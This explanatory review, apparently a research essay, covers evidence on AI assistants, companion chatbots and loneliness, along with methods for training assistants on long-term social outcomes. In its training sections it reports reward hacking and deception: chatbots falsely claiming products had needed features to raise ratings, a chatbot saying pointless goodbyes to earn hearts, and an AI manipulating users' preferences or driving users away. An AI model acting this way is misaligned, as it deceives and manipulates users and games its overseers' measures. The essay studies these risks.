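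Stanford University's summary of the paper, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), states that intense use went with poor well-being among people with smaller networks. But the paper's coefficients imply that intense use went with higher well-being for the average participant, and that this association was stronger for people with few close ties. Zhang and colleagues describe the same result as having many close ties making less difference to the well-being of heavy users. They suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends, but it might also make up for some of the disadvantage of having few.

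The survey can't show which is right, because the researchers questioned everyone only once and didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot. Loneliness may have led people to Character.AI, as Folk and Dunn's year-long survey suggests, and a bereavement or a move to a new city could leave someone with fewer friends, lower well-being and more time for chatbots. The size of the link depends heavily on what the researchers adjust for. In a model that included close ties but not intensity of use, the coefficient for companionship was −0.22 instead of −0.48. Three of the six questions in the well-being score concern loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with few friends would tend to score lower even if they were otherwise content.

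The same team surveyed Character.AI users again for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and 439 of 1,182 participants responded after an average of 12 months. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations gives a very small difference of about −0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of engagement.

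The follow-up gives some evidence of how habits develop. People who had used chatbots intensively at first were using them more for companionship a year later, and disclosing more to them. It gives weaker evidence that chatbots replace time with other people, because the researchers measured both in the same survey. Someone who saw less of their friends because the friends had moved away, and then used a chatbot more, would show the same pattern. Early engagement did not predict later well-being directly, and almost two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the follow-up.

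### Whether companions widen social inequality

As SmarterArticles describes it, *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, a September 2026 paper by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, argues that people use the same product differently depending on their social ties. Someone with close friends and family uses a companion to supplement them, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. Someone who is isolated uses it as a substitute. The isolated person gets less practice with real people and may gradually lose social skills, which makes it harder to find friends and increases reliance on the companion. The paper calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

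The phrase comes from Kraut's research on the early internet. In 2002, his team reported that in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support. The early internet at least connected lonely users with other people, as SmarterArticles points out, while a companion chatbot doesn't need to.

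Zhang, Zhang and Liu's paper is a framework built on existing studies and contains no new trial. One can also argue for the opposite result, because an isolated person has less contact to lose and an evening with a chatbot is more likely to replace an evening alone. SmarterArticles cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom reported loneliness. Thirty of the students said, unprompted, that the chatbot had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, but isolated users may also have something to gain.

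The best experimental evidence that harm is not concentrated among certain users comes from the trial of sycophantic chatbots in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Across their studies, the researchers found that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. They conclude that sycophancy can affect the median user, and that small effects could add up across hundreds of millions of people.

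Their trial could have missed a fairly large difference, though. In the three-week study, the sycophantic chatbot reduced people's preference for human over AI advice by 0.19 standard deviations. If the effect were really 0.25 for people with weak ties and 0.13 for everyone else, a study of this size would usually fail to detect the difference of 0.12. With about 340 people per chatbot, split into halves, the standard error of that difference would be roughly 0.15.

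The trial also gave everyone the same twelve conversations, so it tested whether isolated people react more strongly to the same amount of use. Outside a trial, they may also use chatbots more. Suppose each weekly hour of companionship use raises anyone's loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations. A well-connected person who uses a companion for one hour a week becomes 0.02 standard deviations lonelier, and an isolated person who uses it for five becomes 0.10 lonelier. The gap between them widens even though they are equally sensitive. Ibrahim and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with growing inequality in loneliness, and researchers would have to measure both sensitivity and use to find out whether it is growing.

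### Contacts that a trial of individuals misses

So far, we have assumed that each person's loneliness depends only on their own use of an assistant. But when the bookkeeper stops asking the woman at the next desk for help, she loses a conversation too. An effect of one person's use on someone else is called a spillover.

Suppose everyone in a large office needs help ten times a week. While they have AI assistants, they ask a colleague 30% of the time, so each person asks three questions and, on average, receives three, for a total of six contacts a week. People who give up AI ask a colleague 50% of the time instead.

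If the bookkeeper alone gives up AI, she asks five questions and still receives three, so she has eight contacts, a gain of two. If everyone gives it up, each person asks five and receives five, which makes ten contacts, a gain of four. In general, person $i$ has

$$C_i=10s_i+10\bar{s}$$

contacts a week, where $s_i$ is the share of occasions that person takes to colleagues and $\bar{s}$ is the average share among the others. A person who changes habits alone changes only $s_i$. When everyone changes, $\bar{s}$ rises as well.

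One might hope to find the missing half by running the trial inside a single office, where participants ask each other for help. It doesn't work:

| Share of the office that gives up AI | Contacts of those who give it up | Contacts of those who keep it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Half | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Nearly everyone | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The people who keep AI also receive more questions as others give it up. This increase is the same for both groups, so the difference between them stays at two contacts however large the full effect is. To measure the full gain of four contacts, researchers must compare an office where everyone has given up AI (ten) with one where nobody has (six).

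Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned individuals recruited online from across the United States, who probably didn't know each other. Any extra questions participants asked went to friends and coworkers outside the study, whose loneliness nobody measured. If contacts worked as in the example, the full effect on contact would be twice the effect on participants. It's less clear that the effect on loneliness would double too, because being asked for help can make someone feel needed or just interrupt them.

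Fortune (2026) reports an experiment in which, compared with the control group, people in the chatbot group ate more meals alone, spent less time in person with friends and family, and became lonelier. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong rumination and leave people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. When a user skips a shared meal, the effect on others depends on how many people would have been there. If the user skips dinner with one friend, that friend may eat alone too, whereas the other four people at a family dinner for five would still have company.

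Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that the habits people form with language models also spread to others through conversation. For example, a user who has come to expect instant agreement might become less patient with a friend, who might then be less patient with someone else. This effect would be harder to count than unanswered questions, and their article argues for studying it but does not measure how large it is.

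Researchers have begun to catalog other effects on people who don't use an assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built for one user that came to involve other people. The risks include an assistant drawing sensitive conclusions about someone who has never used it, or revealing one person's stored information to another. The review includes a study only if the other person entered the assistant's operation in some way, for instance through what a user said about them. It might not cover effects on someone like the woman at the next desk, who may never come up in the bookkeeper's conversations.

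### When the full effect is smaller

Spillovers can also make a trial of individuals overstate the effect of everyone giving up AI. One reason is that colleagues have limited time. If only the bookkeeper gives up her assistant, her colleagues still have theirs and can spare a few minutes for her. If everyone gives it up, they all have more questions to answer and more work to do themselves.

Suppose each person can answer at most seven questions every two weeks. While everyone uses AI, each person receives only six, so the bookkeeper's coworkers can easily answer her extra questions, and a trial would still find that she gains two contacts a week. If everyone gave up AI, people would want to ask ten questions every two weeks but would get answers to only seven. Each person would then have seven contacts a week instead of six, so the full effect would be a gain of one contact a week, half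 of what the trial found.

Contact can also move from one person to another. If the bookkeeper gives up AI and has lunch with a colleague who would otherwise have eaten with someone else, she has more social contact, but the office as a whole does not. A trial that measured only her contact would show an increase.

Finally, assistants can benefit people who don't use them. If an assistant helps someone prepare an apology and the conversation goes better, the other person benefits too. A trial of individuals doesn't measure that benefit or the lost questions. The forwarded AI answers that Hou and colleagues' students described work like the first example, since students still get them if they give up AI alone, but not if the whole class does. Nobody knows which of these spillovers is largest, so doubling an individual trial's result would be no safer than leaving it unchanged.

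### Randomizing whole offices, schools and towns

Researchers can measure the full effect by randomly assigning whole groups. They might give an assistant to everyone in some offices and to nobody in others, then compare the average loneliness of all employees, including those who never open it. The same design works for schools, teams and towns. Each group should be large enough to include most of the people its members would ask for help.

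No group contains everyone its members would ask. If 30% of the questions in the example went to people outside the office, and everyone in the office gave up AI, each person would gain 3.4 contacts instead of four. The other 0.6 would go to friends and relatives elsewhere. A trial of towns would miss less than a trial of offices, but researchers can't recruit as many towns.

Researchers can also randomize twice. They first randomly assign each office to have nobody, half or everyone give up AI, and then randomly choose who gives it up in the offices assigned to half. In the example, people who keep AI in these half-and-half offices have seven contacts, compared with six in offices where nobody gives it up. The extra contact is entirely a spillover from their colleagues' change, since these people haven't changed their own use.

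The main cost is that people in one office resemble each other. They share a manager, a building and a busy season, so fifty colleagues provide less information than fifty strangers. Researchers have to multiply the number of participants by the design effect

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ measures how alike its members are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. With 50 people per office and $\rho=0.05$, the design effect is 3.45. A trial that would need 1,600 individuals per group to detect d = 0.1 would then need about 5,500, or 110 offices with AI and another 110 without.

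But if spillovers double the effect to d = 0.2, detecting it takes only a quarter as many people. Each group would need about 1,400 people in 28 offices, fewer than the individual trial needed to detect half the effect. Group trials therefore need the fewest people when spillovers are large, which is also when these trials are most needed.

Researchers have already randomized groups to study other effects of AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classrooms at a Turkish high school, nearly a thousand students in total, to practise mathematics with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Compared with students who never had a chatbot, those with an ordinary one did better in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. The study measured marks, so we don't know from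 it whether classmates also stopped asking each other for help, but a school that allows such a trial could easily add a few questions about that.

None of the loneliness trials described so far assigned whole offices, schools or towns to different groups. One obstacle is that an employer can decide who gets a licence, but most people can still open a free assistant on their phones, so the groups might differ less in their use than the researchers intended.

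### Staggered rollouts

When researchers can't randomize, they can compare places that get a product at different times. Suppose one college gets it a year before another, and during that year loneliness rises by four points at the first college and one point at the second. Loneliness at the first college would probably have risen by one point anyway, as it did at the second, so the estimated effect is three points. This difference-in-differences comparison is valid only if loneliness would have changed by the same amount at both colleges without the product.

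Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004 and then to one group of colleges after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates it reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. After Facebook arrived at a college, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, which the researchers estimated was about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Their evidence suggests that students felt worse because they compared themselves with others.

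This estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined Facebook, so it includes spillovers within the college. It is about the same size as the 0.09 that Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found when individuals gave up Facebook. That similarity is weak evidence that spillovers are small, because the studies are more than a decade apart and measured different outcomes, and Facebook in 2004 had no news feed or mobile app. Facebook also reached selective colleges earlier, but Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that mental health was following a different trend there before it arrived. This makes the comparison between colleges more credible, though it doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed similar without Facebook.

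ChatGPT is harder to study in this way because it became available in most countries on the same day. Employers have introduced assistants more gradually. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant at different times. The agents solved 15% more problems per hour, and customers asked to speak to a manager less often. The second result concerns the agents' interactions with customers, but not their relationships with each other. In a similar study, researchers could count messages between colleagues or ask agents whom they would turn to for help.

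Companies rarely introduce an assistant to their teams in random order. The keenest teams may get it first, and they may already be unusually sociable or busy. A company that plans to equip sixty offices over a year could avoid this problem by drawing lots for the order, then comparing offices that have the assistant with those still waiting. Few people would object, because every office would eventually get it. But the comparison would end when the last office received the assistant, so this design could not measure an effect that takes three years to appear.

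### Products people use because others do

Spillovers also complicate the usual argument that people must benefit from a product if they choose to use it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on this question with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it, and then what it would be worth to them if other students at their college gave it up too. The researchers carried out some of the choices, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

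| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment the average user needs to give it up alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount the average user would pay for everyone to give it up, including themselves | $28 | $10 |

The first row suggests that students benefit from the apps, and the second that the average user would be better off if nobody at college had them. Both can be true because students used the apps partly to avoid being left out, and someone who quits alone misses what everyone else is talking about.

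An assistant differs from TikTok in that much of its benefit to the bookkeeper doesn't depend on her colleagues. Her formula works whether or not they use AI, so she would probably not pay to have the whole office give up assistants. But she may use one partly because her colleagues no longer expect questions, or because her manager now expects everyone to work at the speed AI makes possible. Those reasons would disappear if the whole office stopped using assistants.

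Zhao and colleagues offered people $40 a week to give up AI individually, as in the first row of the table. An employer could also ask about the second row, for example by letting staff vote on whether the whole team should spend a month asking each other certain kinds of question before asking AI. If people wanted $40 to do this alone but would do it for nothing together, the number of licences in use would poorly reflect their preferences.

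## Training on outcomes that appear weeks later

A developer who cares how much people see each other could try to train an assistant for that outcome. Nobody seems to have published results from an assistant trained on its users' loneliness or social contact, measured weeks later. The closest published systems learned from the simulated results of a purchase or from the hearts users put on messages. But researchers have proposed several methods, from grading longer stretches of conversation to limiting the harm across all users.

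### Scoring whole conversations

The smallest change is to grade a whole conversation instead of one reply. Raters or an AI judge read two complete transcripts and choose the better one, and training makes the kinds of reply that led to the better conversation more likely. Anderson and colleagues would favour conversations that end with less regret or more clarity. They also describe two signals that are easier to collect, because people can only report regret later.

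The easiest option is to have a grader check each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting users to consider someone else's perspective, or comforting them without endorsing what they did. But researchers would first have to show that such replies lead to better outcomes.

The other signal comes from a model that reads the conversation so far and predicts how it will turn out. If $s_t$ is the conversation before reply $t$ and $\Phi(s_t)$ is the prediction, the reward for that reply becomes

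$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose the bookkeeper is discussing the quarrel with her sister, and the model predicts an outcome of 0.4. The assistant asks how the lunch looked to her sister, the prediction rises to 0.6, and the reply's reward increases by 0.2. If the next reply flatters her and the prediction drops to 0.5, that reply's reward decreases by 0.1. When the developer sets the prediction $\Phi$ to zero at the end of the conversation, these adjustments sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, the negative of the initial prediction, which no reply can change. The method can therefore speed up training without changing which assistant scores best. The developer still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

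Long transcripts are hard to grade. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites a benchmark on which both reward models and AI judges became much less accurate as the sequences they compared grew longer. A grader also needs to know when each message was written. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but the second user may be in more danger.

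Better grading of conversations would help with the quarrel, because the transcript contains evidence of how the assistant handled it. It would do little about the forty questions the bookkeeper asked at work, because none of those conversations mentions the woman at the next desk.

### Rating advice after its consequences

People can often judge advice better once they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on this kind of hindsight feedback. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who can't see all the features of three products. When the researchers trained it on ratings given right after the conversation, it learned to claim that televisions had the resolution the shopper needed when none of them did. Satisfaction rose during training while the value of the shoppers' decisions fell.

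The researchers' alternative used a larger language model to simulate the shopper's decision and its consequences, such as discovering that the new television lacked the feature. The simulated shopper rated the chatbot only after seeing those consequences. They depended on the product's real features, so the chatbot could no longer raise its score by raising expectations. Simulation also spares real people from making bad purchases.

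The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. They gave each person a list of requirements and randomly assigned them one of the two chatbots. They scored each decision −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
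|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference. The improvement also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a separate benchmark, the chatbot trained with hindsight was slightly less sycophantic than the original model, and the one trained on immediate ratings was slightly more sycophantic.

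Shopping is an easy case because a television either has a given feature or doesn't. Liang and colleagues tested only shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. They note that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages.

Real users can also rate advice later. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with an assistant immediately, then again when they open an email on the same subject. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32 of them (p = 0.045). One participant had relied on ChatGPT to tell colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence, then learned from a colleague that the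 policy had been repealed.

This is weak evidence that later ratings are lower. The 71 pairs come from only eight people, trust was one of several ratings, and most of the conversations were about homework. The repeated questions may also have made people more critical. One participant said the questions made her more aware of how readily the assistant affirmed her. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings and don't claim that the later ratings are the correct ones.

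Hindsight has a more basic limit for social effects. The bookkeeper can mark the answer down if her firm refuses to pay for the hotel breakfast, but she won't find out that she would have become friends with the woman at the next desk. A simulation could describe the office a year later, but its designers would need to know how forty fewer questions affect a friendship, which no study has measured. The assistant would learn to send her to colleagues if the designers assumed that displaced contact matters most, or to answer as fast as possible if they assumed that saved time does.

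### Subtracting predicted harm

A developer could instead collect early signals and later outcomes from the same people, and learn to predict one from the other. For example, researchers might record in the first week which questions people would otherwise have asked a colleague, and measure contact and loneliness three months later. An early, cheap measurement used in this way is a surrogate. If it predicts the later outcome well, the developer can estimate the harm $\hat h(x,y)$ of a reply immediately and subtract it from the score:

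$$r_\lambda(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\hat h(x,y)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much predicted harm counts. Suppose the bookkeeper asks how firmly to word a reminder to a client, and $\hat h$ is the predicted loss, in minutes, of conversation with other people. One reply contains a finished email, and another contains the same email plus a suggestion to check with the colleague who knows the client.

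| Reply | Score $r$ | Predicted loss $\hat h$ | $r-0.2\,\hat h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished email | 2.4 | 3 minutes | 1.8 |
| Finished email and suggestion | 2.1 | 1 minute | 1.9 |

Without the penalty, the plain email scores 0.3 points higher than the suggestion, but with $\lambda=0.2$ it scores 0.1 points lower. The ranking reverses at $\lambda=0.15$, so a developer who chooses a higher value is deciding that a minute of conversation is worth more than 0.15 points.

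Small errors in the prediction can teach the assistant a strong preference between two equally good replies. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and $\beta$ is 0.05, as in the earlier example. Without the penalty, the exact solution makes the plain email about 400 times as likely as the reply with the suggestion. With the penalty, the reply with the suggestion becomes about seven times as likely as the plain email. But if the reply with the suggestion actually reduces conversation by 1.5 minutes instead of the predicted 1, the two replies are equally good.

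The prediction also has to cover an answer's net effect, including both the time it frees and the conversation it replaces. A penalty based only on the lost conversation would make the assistant worse at its work and might reduce the bookkeeper's contact with people.

A surrogate can fail even when it predicts well. Suppose people who mention their colleagues by name tend to be less lonely. An assistant that gets its users to type more names won't make them less lonely, because the names reflect friendships that already exist. The same doubt applies to the hearts that Han and colleagues used partly as a surrogate for retention, although they adjusted the correlation for how many prompts people sent on their first day. Thumbs-up ratings also predicted retention, though less strongly, and thumbs-down ratings predicted that people would leave.

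The best way to check a surrogate is to run a series of randomized trials in which some versions of the assistant improve it and others don't, and see whether the outcome changes with it. Too few trials have measured loneliness for anyone to do this yet.

Another source of predictions is to estimate a person's questionnaire score from what they write. Mitchell and colleagues propose using such estimates as rewards in training, but warn that existing models are at best weak approximations that work in particular contexts, and that many of the underlying scales have a Western bias. The estimates may also miss people who are lonely but never mention it, so a penalty based on them would mostly affect users who write openly about their feelings. These are strong reasons to validate the estimates before using them in training.

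### Limiting the average harm

Instead of choosing $\lambda$, a developer could choose how much harm to allow and maximize the score within that limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest turning long-term measurements into constraints of this kind. In the notation of the training formula, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[\hat h]\le c$$

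where $c$ is the highest average harm the developer accepts. During training, an algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the average is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. If the developer in the example allows an average loss of 2 minutes, the algorithm settles at $\lambda=0.15$, where the assistant gives each reply half the time.

A limit is easier to explain to the public than an exchange rate between points and minutes, and it can also guard against overoptimizing one signal. Han and colleagues think rewarding hearts only when a reply is also very helpful might have prevented the pointless goodbyes, but they left this for future work. Anderson and colleagues would set explicit bounds on unjustified agreement and manipulation, so that gains elsewhere can't make up for either.

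A limit on average harm does not control who bears that harm, which matters most if it falls on isolated users. Developers could set a separate limit for these users, but identifying them would require collecting sensitive information.

The limit also needs to cover people who don't use the assistant, since the woman at the next desk loses the same minutes as the bookkeeper. Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they optimize, over what period, by which values, and how the benefits and harms are distributed. They treat this as a problem of balancing several objectives over time and don't propose a formula.

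### One score for hundreds of replies

All these methods depend at some point on measured outcomes, which are hard to connect to particular replies. Suppose a user gets 400 replies in a month and then fills in one loneliness questionnaire. The simplest training algorithm would give all 400 replies the same credit. If the user is less lonely because an old friend has moved back to town, the algorithm still makes all the replies more likely, including the flattering ones.

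With enough users, such accidents average out, because friends move back regardless of what an assistant writes. But if changing all 400 replies reduces loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, each change contributes an average of 0.00025 standard deviations. To detect an effect that small, a trial that changed one reply per person would need about 250 million people in each group.

The prediction model $\Phi$ can divide the credit more finely by rewarding replies that improve the predicted outcome. But it must learn from the same questionnaires, so it reduces the problem only if it finds patterns that many users share. For example, it might learn that people tend to do better after replies that mention someone they could ask.

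Developers can avoid much of the problem by changing one trait in all of a user's conversations, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. If the effects add up, they could also vary ten traits independently and test them all on the same people. They would learn whether the assistant should mention colleagues more often, but not which of the bookkeeper's forty questions called for it.

### How many people a comparison needs

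To compare two versions of an assistant, a developer randomly assigns users to one or the other and measures the outcome weeks later. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

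Loneliness before the trial predicts loneliness afterward, and adjusting for it removes some of the variation between people. If the two scores correlate at $\rho$, the required number shrinks to $(1-\rho^2)$ times the original. With a correlation of 0.7, it falls by about half:

| Effect size | People per group | With a baseline score, $\rho=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d=0.10$ | 1,570 | 800 |
| $d=0.02$ | 39,000 | 20,000 |

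The lower row is probably more realistic. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of about 0.10 when people gave up assistants almost entirely, and two versions of the same assistant should usually differ by less than that. An effect of 0.02 could still matter. If it applied to everyone, the earlier calculation gives about 260,000 more severely lonely people per 100 million.

Without a baseline score, a trial of this size needs 78,000 people, which is less than 0.01% of a billion users. If only 5% of those invited agree to answer questionnaires, the company has to invite about 1.6 million, and the people who agree may differ from the rest. Adjusting for a baseline score doesn't correct for that difference or for people dropping out. A large company could run a few such trials a year, but not one for each of the thousands of small adjustments that training normally involves.

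### Rewards for changing the users

Suppose a developer overcame these difficulties and rewarded an assistant for making its users less lonely. Loneliness depends on both how much company a person has and how much she wants, so the assistant could reduce it by helping her find more company or by persuading her to want less. Someone who wants ten hours of company a week and has six is four hours short. An assistant that helps her find two more hours reduces the shortfall to two. One that gradually persuades her that six hours is plenty reduces it to zero and earns a higher reward.

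*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem in general. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100 points, but it turns him into a believer who gives 100 points to each one after that. If the AI counts Bob's ratings as he gives them, ten rounds of conspiracy theories earn it 800 points. Converting him is therefore the best strategy over any period longer than two rounds, although he would have objected at the start.

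Judging an assistant by the user's original wishes has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who starts out endorsing some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The same rule would make an assistant treat a shy student's wish to be left alone as permanent.

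The researchers compared eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when people's preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was so cautious that it would often have the AI do nothing. The researchers are still fairly optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

An assistant can also improve its results by changing who uses it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender system that predicts clicks more accurately after driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Similarly, if the loneliest tenth of an assistant's users found it cold and left, average loneliness among the remaining users would fall even if no one became less lonely. Developers can prevent this error by following up with everyone who started using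 a version, including those who later stopped.

Changes in what people want are harder to detect. A developer could measure how often users see other people as well as how lonely they feel, and treat it as a warning sign if users felt less lonely while seeing fewer people. But some people become content with less company, and an assistant that pushed them to socialize more would also be changing what they want.

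Carroll and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and Krueger and colleagues used small simulations, so neither shows that a real assistant would learn to lower people's expectations. The signal from a monthly questionnaire may be too noisy for an assistant to learn much from it. But the risk grows as the signal improves, because any signal strong enough for an assistant to learn how to help people also lets it learn how to influence them.

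### Suggestions that nobody follows

Developers might prefer to reward something they can see in a conversation, such as whether the assistant suggested calling a friend, but the assistant can earn that reward even if the user never makes the call.

Suppose an assistant suggests calling a friend in 50 of every 1,000 conversations, usually when the user has just mentioned that friend, and 30% of those users make the call. That is 15 calls. A developer who expects the same success rate would predict 300 calls if the assistant were trained to make the suggestion in every conversation. But most of the new suggestions would come after questions about unrelated topics, such as spreadsheets. If only 2% of all 1,000 users made the call, there would be 20 calls, and many people would have learned to ignore the advice.

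Han and colleagues' chatbot failed in a similar way when it learned to say pointless goodbyes. In its training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. *To Align Long, Plan Short* cites research in which errors among the highest-scoring answers did the most damage. Training pushes a model toward those answers, so a measure that is accurate for ordinary replies can still fail.

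A developer could reward calls that users say they have made. This is better, but the assistant might then learn to press users until they say they have called. Checking their phone records would be a serious intrusion. Even real calls can be poor evidence, since the bookkeeper might phone her sister every evening because an app keeps reminding her, without either of them enjoying it.

### Choosing between finished models

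One way to address these problems is to keep long-term outcomes out of training. A developer would train several assistants, run a trial with each, and release the one whose users do best. The training algorithm would never receive a loneliness score, so it couldn't learn to manipulate one. Anderson and colleagues suggest something close to this as a first step. They would evaluate assistants using voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, and train on those follow-ups only once researchers have validated them.

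Krueger and colleagues tested whether choosing among learners differs much from training them. They trained many learners side by side, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changed the copies' settings. In one experiment, each learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. A learner that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. The learners were designed to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should never have cooperated, and when they were trained alone they almost never did.

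When the training method selected from a large population of learners, the learners often cooperated, even though none had an incentive to invest in its own future. Those that happened to cooperate scored better when the method compared them, so it copied them.

The researchers found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where articles could change readers' interests and drive some readers away. Selecting recommenders for accuracy made them accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. This extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weaker ones apparently couldn't benefit from changing their readers.

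Krueger and colleagues also tried to fix this problem by repeatedly moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had made earlier. This largely worked in the simple experiments but not in the news simulation. It would also be poorly suited to loneliness, because if users switched to a different version of an assistant every week, nobody could tell which version had affected them after three months.

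A company that chooses between two assistants a few times a year applies far less optimization pressure than these experiments did. Neither assistant was trained to influence loneliness scores, so the choice can only favour influence that arose by accident. But if the company builds each new version from the last winner, or has software search hundreds of training recipes for the one with the best outcomes, it is slowly training on those outcomes. The reply works for occasional choices but becomes weaker the more often a company repeats them.

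A company that picks the version with the best results may be picking one that did well by chance. If ten versions have identical effects and 1,570 people try each, the best one will typically look about 0.04 standard deviations better than the average, but releasing it would gain the company nothing. These trials are better used to reject a version that does clearly worse than the current one, since that takes fewer comparisons and leaves less room for luck.

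The company could also choose a version using only some of the outcomes and check the others afterward. For example, it might choose based on loneliness, then look at how many people users had met and how much social contact they said they wanted. If users of the chosen version were less lonely but met fewer people and wanted less social contact than before, the company should suspect that the assistant had lowered their expectations.

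## Behaviour rules, tests before release and monitoring after it

A company can try to protect its users' social lives by writing rules for how its assistant should treat people's relationships, testing new versions against those rules, and monitoring users after release. This requires much less data than training the assistant on outcomes such as users' loneliness scores, and companies already do some of it.

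### Two companies' rules

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how its models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which bars the assistant from entering a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user writes that their friends never understand them and that they might stop talking to all of them. In the good reply, the assistant sympathizes, warns that this could leave the user lonelier, and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. In the bad reply, the assistant agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on it instead.

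OpenAI gave this section its highest level of authority, so neither users nor the developers of other apps can override it. The company writes that it prefers rules users can change, to avoid being paternalistic, and makes a rule absolute only when it thinks the broad range of users and developers needs it. It has since added principles for teenagers, which include encouraging offline relationships. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

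Anthropic leaves more to its model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) accepts reliance on Claude that a person would "endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having "other beneficial sources of support".

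Askell and colleagues avoid a fixed rule such as always recommending professional help. They worry that a model trained to recommend it even when that doesn't help the person would learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. A user who only wants to vent can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, if there are no signs of risk. Companies that build on Claude can also have it play a companion, within the bounds of honesty.

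Neither document gives an assistant much reason to hesitate before answering the bookkeeper's forty questions. Even on reflection, she would probably endorse relying on it for spreadsheet formulas, because nobody has told her what else she might be giving up.

### One reply for a thousand people

Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best way to answer all of them. They describe its decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". Their main example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, but the same reasoning can apply to social effects. OpenAI similarly treats its default rules as choices that help in many cases but won't suit every user.

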